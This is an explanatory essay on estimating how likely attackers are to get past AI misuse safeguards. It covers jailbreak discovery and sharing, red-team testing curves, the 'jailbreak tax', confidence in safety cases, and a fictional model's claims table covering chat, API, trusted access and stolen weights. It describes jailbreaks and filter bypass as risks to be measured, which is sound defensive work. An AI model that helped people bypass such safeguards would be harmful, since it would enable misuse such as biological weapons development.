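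Other industries use both kinds of evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. The paper recommends the same for AI, but notes that the opacity of current models makes strong guarantees hard to provide. It also criticises published AI risk estimates for often ignoring how the probabilities of different events depend on each other.

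### One discovery, many attackers

Failures caused by different users depend on each other because attackers share what they learn. Suppose 1,000 people want a particular failure and each has a 1% chance of causing it this year. If the failures were independent, the provider should expect about ten and would almost certainly see at least one. If instead the 1% came entirely from the chance that somebody publishes a method that works for everyone, there would be a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but a provider prepared for ten failures would be overwhelmed by 1,000.

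Once a method is published, people can also use it without the access needed to find it. For example, a person beat Go programs with a strategy that took grey-box access to find. Something similar has happened with cyberattacks that use AI agents. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored campaign had organised largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, and free software reproduced much of it. Anthropic now considers the sophistication of an attack a poor guide to who is behind it.

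A weight leak would increase the risk from people who never download the weights, because someone else could use the leaked copy to find attacks that work on the public service and then post them.

An estimate for chat users has to include such discoveries. Suppose they have a 1% chance of causing the failure with methods they find themselves. There is also a 20% chance that someone with more access will publish a method that works in the chat window before the provider can block it, which would raise their chance to 50%. The total is

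0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%.

Making it twice as hard for chat users to find their own methods would reduce this only to 10.4%. Halving the chance that a published method gets through, for instance by blocking new methods faster, would reduce it to 5.9%.

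## Stating the probabilities in a safety case

After estimating failure probabilities for several kinds of attacker, a developer must decide whether to release the model and must give reasons that others can check. It can do this by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is small enough to test.

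*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant offered through an API. The developer argues that safeguards keep the expected harm below a fixed threshold. It can't argue that the assistant lacks the ability to do harm, because the assistant would be dangerously helpful without safeguards.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

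The attacker in this case is a novice, someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer then measures how much work the safeguards add:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get answers. They can reword requests, split them up and take them in any order.
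3. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.
4. The developer draws a curve for each tester, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

The time attackers lose to account bans is measured separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers are only notified when they would have been banned, and the hours needed to get a new account are added to their recorded time. A second team measures how many hours it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester fulfils 20 requests in 30 hours with four bans, and a new account takes ten hours, the curve shows 20 requests in 70 hours.

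The next step converts hours into harm. Suppose a novice using the unprotected assistant makes *Q* requests a week, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) weeks, the model assumes that

chance of success with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* weeks.

Safeguards therefore slow novices down without changing what they do. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the harm from each success, times the chance of success averaged over how long novices are willing to spend.

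In the invented example below, the safeguards double the time an attempt needs, so a 12-week attempt gets as far as a 6-week attempt would without them.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 30 weeks | 5% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
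| Average | | 0.065% | 0.48% | 0.12% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unprotected assistant would add 0.083 successes a year, or about one every 12 years. The protected one would add 0.011, or about one every 90 years. The developer multiplies this by the harm from a success and compares the result with the threshold. (The paper's printed formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one. This looks like a slip, since it would make the comparison meaningless.)

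The model underestimates risk when safeguards are very strong. If safeguards made everything take five times as long, a novice would make only as much progress in 30 weeks as in six weeks without them, for a 0.3% chance of success. The same novice would have a 1% chance working alone, so the model implies that the assistant would prevent attacks. But a sensible novice would stop using the assistant, so developers should use the higher of the two probabilities.

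### One month to respond

Because safeguards can fail after release, the developer in the example keeps testing, pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and searches social media and black markets for them. It also promises that if the estimated risk is going to exceed the threshold, it will correct the deployment within one month, restricting access if nothing else works.

Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they show how to test it. They simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still had most of their project left to do. A developer that reacted within a month would have done so well before the risk passed the threshold.

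The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract any new attackers, which is doubtful if the jailbreak gets into the news. The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem, and the paper is inconsistent about what the developer has to notice. In the summary, the month starts when risk is rising towards the threshold, but in one line of the full argument, it starts when risk is already above the threshold. Under the second version, the developer could keep its promise and still exceed the threshold for a month.

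In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic makes a similar assumption about biological weapons, that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It also reports that fixing the jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer than it had hoped. A one-month rule is too slow for harms that need only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

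### Are the testers better than the attackers?

The calculation depends on the testers' curves, so the safety case includes a claim that the average tester is more competent than the average novice, has at least the same resources, and has good reasons to try hard. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and pays them a bonus for success. These testers own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the release to go ahead. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others.

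Some of the rules also favour the testers. They can start with the easiest requests, and they learn how good each answer was, whereas a real novice may not recognise a wrong one. For a single novice working alone, the claim seems reasonable.

The argument from the testers' skill is weaker for novices as a group, because they can use methods that far more skilled people have published. Continued testing is supposed to catch these methods, so the argument is only as reliable as the developer's search for published jailbreaks.

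A more serious problem is that the attacker may not be a novice. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, a September 2026 report from the company described several cases in which scientific researchers had used its models for this purpose. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Because these are only the cases Anthropic caught, they don't show what share of attackers are scientists. But a safety case limited to novices leaves out scientists who have already tried to misuse models in this way.

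A trained researcher needs fewer answers than a novice, can spot mistakes, and can make a dangerous task look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives this ability to disguise a task as a reason for launching Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Testers chosen for their skill at jailbreaking may not have this ability. The example safety case includes a claim, supported by expert judgement, that novices are the only route to serious harm. A developer that can't defend this claim needs a second set of curves from testers with scientific training.

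### Whether a bypassed model is still useful

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still leave the attacker with poor answers, because many jailbreaks make the request harder for the model to understand. Researchers call this loss of quality a *jailbreak tax*. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it for 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, in place of dangerous requests.

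Jailbreaking lowered the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, by 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length, and it still beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions. The strongest jailbreak in the study, an automated attack that needs only black-box access, lowered Opus 4.6's score by just 2%. That jailbreak also got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on the three protected models.

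The loss was larger on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. Attackers who need a model to carry out a long project may therefore lose much more performance than those who need facts. The study covers only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current filters.

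The four researchers, all at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases not rely on the jailbreak tax. Anthropic's own report three months earlier had relied on it to some extent. One of its reasons for thinking the remaining risk was small was that, in limited testing, many jailbreaks reduced the model's abilities, often severely. The later results make that reason much weaker for the most capable models.

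The example safety case uses the grader's score to account for any helpfulness lost when a model is jailbroken. If a jailbroken model's answer is 90% as helpful as an unprotected model's, it counts as 0.9 of a request. A developer can make this adjustment if it has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. Otherwise, it should assume that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unprotected one.

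### How sure is the developer of its own number?

If a developer concludes that the probability of failure is at most 1%, the argument for that figure could itself be wrong, for example because the testers were unskilled. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation with a weather forecast. If a forecaster who predicts sun is wrong one time in 20, we might have 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster is, and it would mean the same if the forecast had been a 30% chance of rain.

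The two probabilities combine in a simple way. If *e* is the limit in the claim, *c* is the confidence that the claim is true, and *w* is the probability of failure if it is false, the overall probability of failure is at most

*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *w*.

With *e* = 1%, *c* = 95% and *w* = 20%, this is 0.95% + 1% = 1.95%. More than half of the total comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Reducing *e* tenfold, to 0.1%, would only lower the total to about 1.1%. Past a certain point, a developer gains more by finding flaws in its argument than by lowering *e*.

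To estimate *c*, Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. People first check that the argument is logically sound, which includes searching for objections. They then give each basic claim a probability and combine the probabilities. They can multiply them, which assumes that the claims are independent. A more cautious option is to add up the doubts, so two claims with 5% doubt each give at least 90% confidence together.

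Small doubts about each part of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues applied both options to a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks, and needed about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% overall. The example case by Clymer and colleagues rests on about ten claims. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be 60% if the doubts were independent, and could be as low as 50%. If a single underlying mistake accounted for all the doubts, overall confidence would be 95%.

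With this arithmetic, dividing an argument into more steps lowers the result even when the extra detail improves the argument. Confidence rises when different kinds of evidence support the same claim. For example, testers might find no universal jailbreak, and a separate search of black markets might find none for sale. If one of these findings turns out to be flawed, the other can still support the claim.

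Reports sometimes merge the two probabilities into one word. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report's argument about misaligned models supports a risk rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it was less certain than before. That choice is cautious, but a reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown or trusts its own analysis less.

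### A claim for each way in

A safety case also has to specify which product it covers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, rather than once per model. The same model may have different safeguards for different customers and on different platforms. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its real-time filters. A few hundred other users also had exemptions, and a separate government product didn't require the filters.

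GovAI's six other recommendations include shared benchmarks that also measure how often filters block harmless requests, stricter requirements as models become more helpful with biology, and extra oversight where vetted researchers face fewer restrictions. GovAI also sketches combined "safeguard levels" to show which attackers a deployment can withstand.

A developer can state a separate claim for each configuration in the following form:

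> For attackers with access *a*, budget *b* and knowledge *k*, the probability of failure F within period *T* is at most *e*, with confidence *c*, under these assumptions. The claim is void if any of these events occurs.

The table fills in this form for Heron, a fictional model. *F* means that one attacker gets usable answers to at least half of 200 forbidden requests, as judged by two specialists. *T* is the six months after release. Each column is for a single attacker who has the stated access and tries to cause the failure.

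| | Chat | API | Trusted access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and budget | One amateur, 20 hours, one account | Two experts, four weeks, 50,000 queries, 20 accounts | One dishonest employee of an approved laboratory, one login | Ten people, six months, $1 million |
| Knowledge of the defences | Anything published | Anything published | Which filters are off | Full details of the model |
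| Test result | None of 150 testers succeeded | One of ten teams succeeded | 12 of 20 staged attempts succeeded before staff closed the account | A copy without refusals gave usable answers to 70% of requests |
| Limit *e* | 5% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Confidence *c* | 85% | 85% | 80% | Not needed |
| Main assumption | Published jailbreaks add at most 3 percentage points | The teams were as good as real experts | Staff respond as quickly as in the test | None |
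| Void if | A universal jailbreak stays public for over three days | The API returns more information or a filter changes | Vetting or monitoring changes | Never |

The limits are higher than the observed success rates because the tests were small. When none of 150 testers succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2%, and the developer adds 3 percentage points for jailbreaks that someone might publish later. One success in ten is an observed rate of 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. For trusted access, 12 successes in 20 mean the true rate could be as high as 78%.

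The confidence figures allow 5% for doubt in these bounds, plus 10% for the chance that the developer's assumptions are wrong. For trusted access, where the developer has less experience, the 10% rises to 15%. Treating a statistical bound as a degree of belief is an approximation, and the extra 10% or 15% is a judgement. The safety case should state both, so that a reader who disagrees can substitute other figures.

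The developer makes no safety claim for stolen weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, points out that monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all require a deployment the developer controls. The review is discussing openly released weights, but the developer has no control over a thief's copy either. Preventing thieves from misusing Heron therefore depends on keeping the weights secure, and the developer has to estimate the chance of theft separately.

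The full API claim is: "If two experts spend four weeks attacking Heron through the API in the six months after release, with 50,000 queries, 20 accounts and only public knowledge of its defences, the probability that they get usable answers to at least half of the 200 requests is at most 40%. We are 85% confident in this, assuming our test teams were as good as real experts. The claim no longer applies if the API returns more information or a filter changes."

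An outsider can check this claim. Suppose a regulator hires ten new teams with the same budget and eight of them succeed. If the true probability of success were 40% or less, the chance of eight or more successes would be at most about 1%, so the regulator could reasonably reject the claim.

A developer should state the events that would void a claim as carefully as the probability. The Next Web reported that contractors used Anthropic's models with the biological filters off, and those contractors would have needed their own column in such a table. A condition like "void if any group of users has the filters off" helps only if someone regularly looks for such groups, so the developer should name the person who checks each condition and say how often.

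### What a single number would hide

Suppose 1,000 people attack Heron in its first six months. Of these, 970 use the chat window, 25 are teams using the API, four have trusted access and one has the weights. (Each team counts as one attacker.) If every limit in the table were exactly right, the average success rate would be

(970 × 5% + 25 × 40% + 4 × 80% + 1 × 100%) / 1,000 = 6.3%.

A developer could truthfully announce that 94% of attacks on Heron fail. This figure is a poor guide to the risk from the expert team, whose chance of success may be six times the average, or from the thief, who can't be stopped at all. The average success rate is low mainly because most attackers are amateurs.

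The average can also fall when the risk rises. If another 1,000 amateurs joined in, the average probability of success per attacker would drop from 6.3% to 5.6%, while the expected number of successful attackers would rise from about 63 to 113.

Choosing the highest figure instead would give 100%, whatever the developer did to its filters. Many readers would take a headline figure of 5%, from the chat column, as the chance that anyone at all succeeds in six months, but with 970 amateurs at 5% each, the developer should expect nearly 50 successes. The table is longer than a single figure but still short enough for an executive to read before approving a release.

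### What companies and regulators ask for

Companies mostly state these risks in words. In its February report, Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". To support this rating, it considered different kinds of access separately: a public jailbreak, a private one that the attacker finds or buys, misuse of a trusted exemption, and stolen weights. But it stated its conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "plausible", which a reader can't combine or test.

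The report contains one forecast that an outsider could check. Anthropic had expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, where "publicly known" meant easy to find with an ordinary internet search. It knew of no such jailbreak in more than six months. If one had been available on 60 of those days, the forecast would clearly have been wrong.

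System cards give less information about how likely an attacker is to succeed. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and describes a "wider safety margin" against cyber misuse. Neither statement gives an upper limit on what an attacker with a given budget could do. The earlier card for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body. The company corrected the summary on 25 June 2026. Because the card attached no numbers to these terms, readers couldn't judge how much the difference mattered.

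Outsiders can still examine a verbal rating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of the February report about the risk from AI automating research. It had access to non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low". METR could criticise the reasoning, but it couldn't test the rating the way a regulator could test the claim about Heron's API, because the rating didn't include a number or specify an attacker.

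Company safety frameworks are similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison, found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine policies and commitments to safeguards at deployment in twelve. Only xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark score is easier to check than a verbal description, but it measures a model's performance on one test, not a particular attacker's chance of success.

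The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, published in 2025, come closest to the template. Under these principles, a developer defines the attacker and the harm, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans for reassessment after release, and then argues that all this is sufficient. The example safety case follows these steps, and three of its six authors work at the institute. Under the principles, the developer can choose how much risk is acceptable and whether to express it in numbers.

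The European Union's Code of Practice goes further in one respect, because signatories must estimate both the probability and severity of harm. But they can give the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A company could satisfy these requirements with a completed version of the template, or with a table of words like "unlikely" and "severe".

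FAR.AI has proposed a narrower standard that is much easier to check. Timm and colleagues would require developers, at a minimum, to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. They report that several frontier models don't meet this standard. Passing would show that a model resists known attacks, so it could support the chat column of a table like Heron's. It would be weak evidence for the API column, where experts have four weeks to find new attacks.

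A standard form would also help governments raise objections. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that officials informally raised concerns that people could get around Fable's safeguards. With a written claim, they could have said which assumption they doubted.

### The case against numbers

Many safety engineers distrust methods that put a number on confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that people proposing these methods usually illustrated them with examples and seldom tested whether they worked. Some of the methods gave implausible results. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. Several doubted that anyone could reduce a complicated body of evidence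 to a single reliable figure.

Even people who use these methods are careful with the results. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute confidence figures from Assurance 2.0 mean little, and recommend using them to compare arguments or find the weakest part of one. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. If a developer makes every input pessimistic, the model may produce so many false alarms that people start ignoring them. "At most 5%" may also look more scientific than it is, and executives may remember the number but forget the assumptions behind it.

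These are good objections to a bare number, especially for *c*, but a developer that avoids numbers still has to make the same judgements. When it releases a model because the risk is "low", it has decided that the testers were good enough and that a leak is unlikely enough. Words make it harder for anyone else to find out what the developer assumed, and two people can agree on "low" while one means 1% and the other means 10%.

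The objections are also weaker for some numbers than for others. Heron's 40% comes from ten counted trials, which anyone with enough money can repeat. Its 85% is mostly judgement, so the developer could give a range, such as 70% to 90%, and explain what would move it up or down. With *w* at 100%, the overall limit for an API attacker would then be between 46% and 58%. The developer doesn't need to settle the exact confidence if the release would be acceptable even at 58%. If it would be acceptable only at 46%, the developer should hire more test teams before release.
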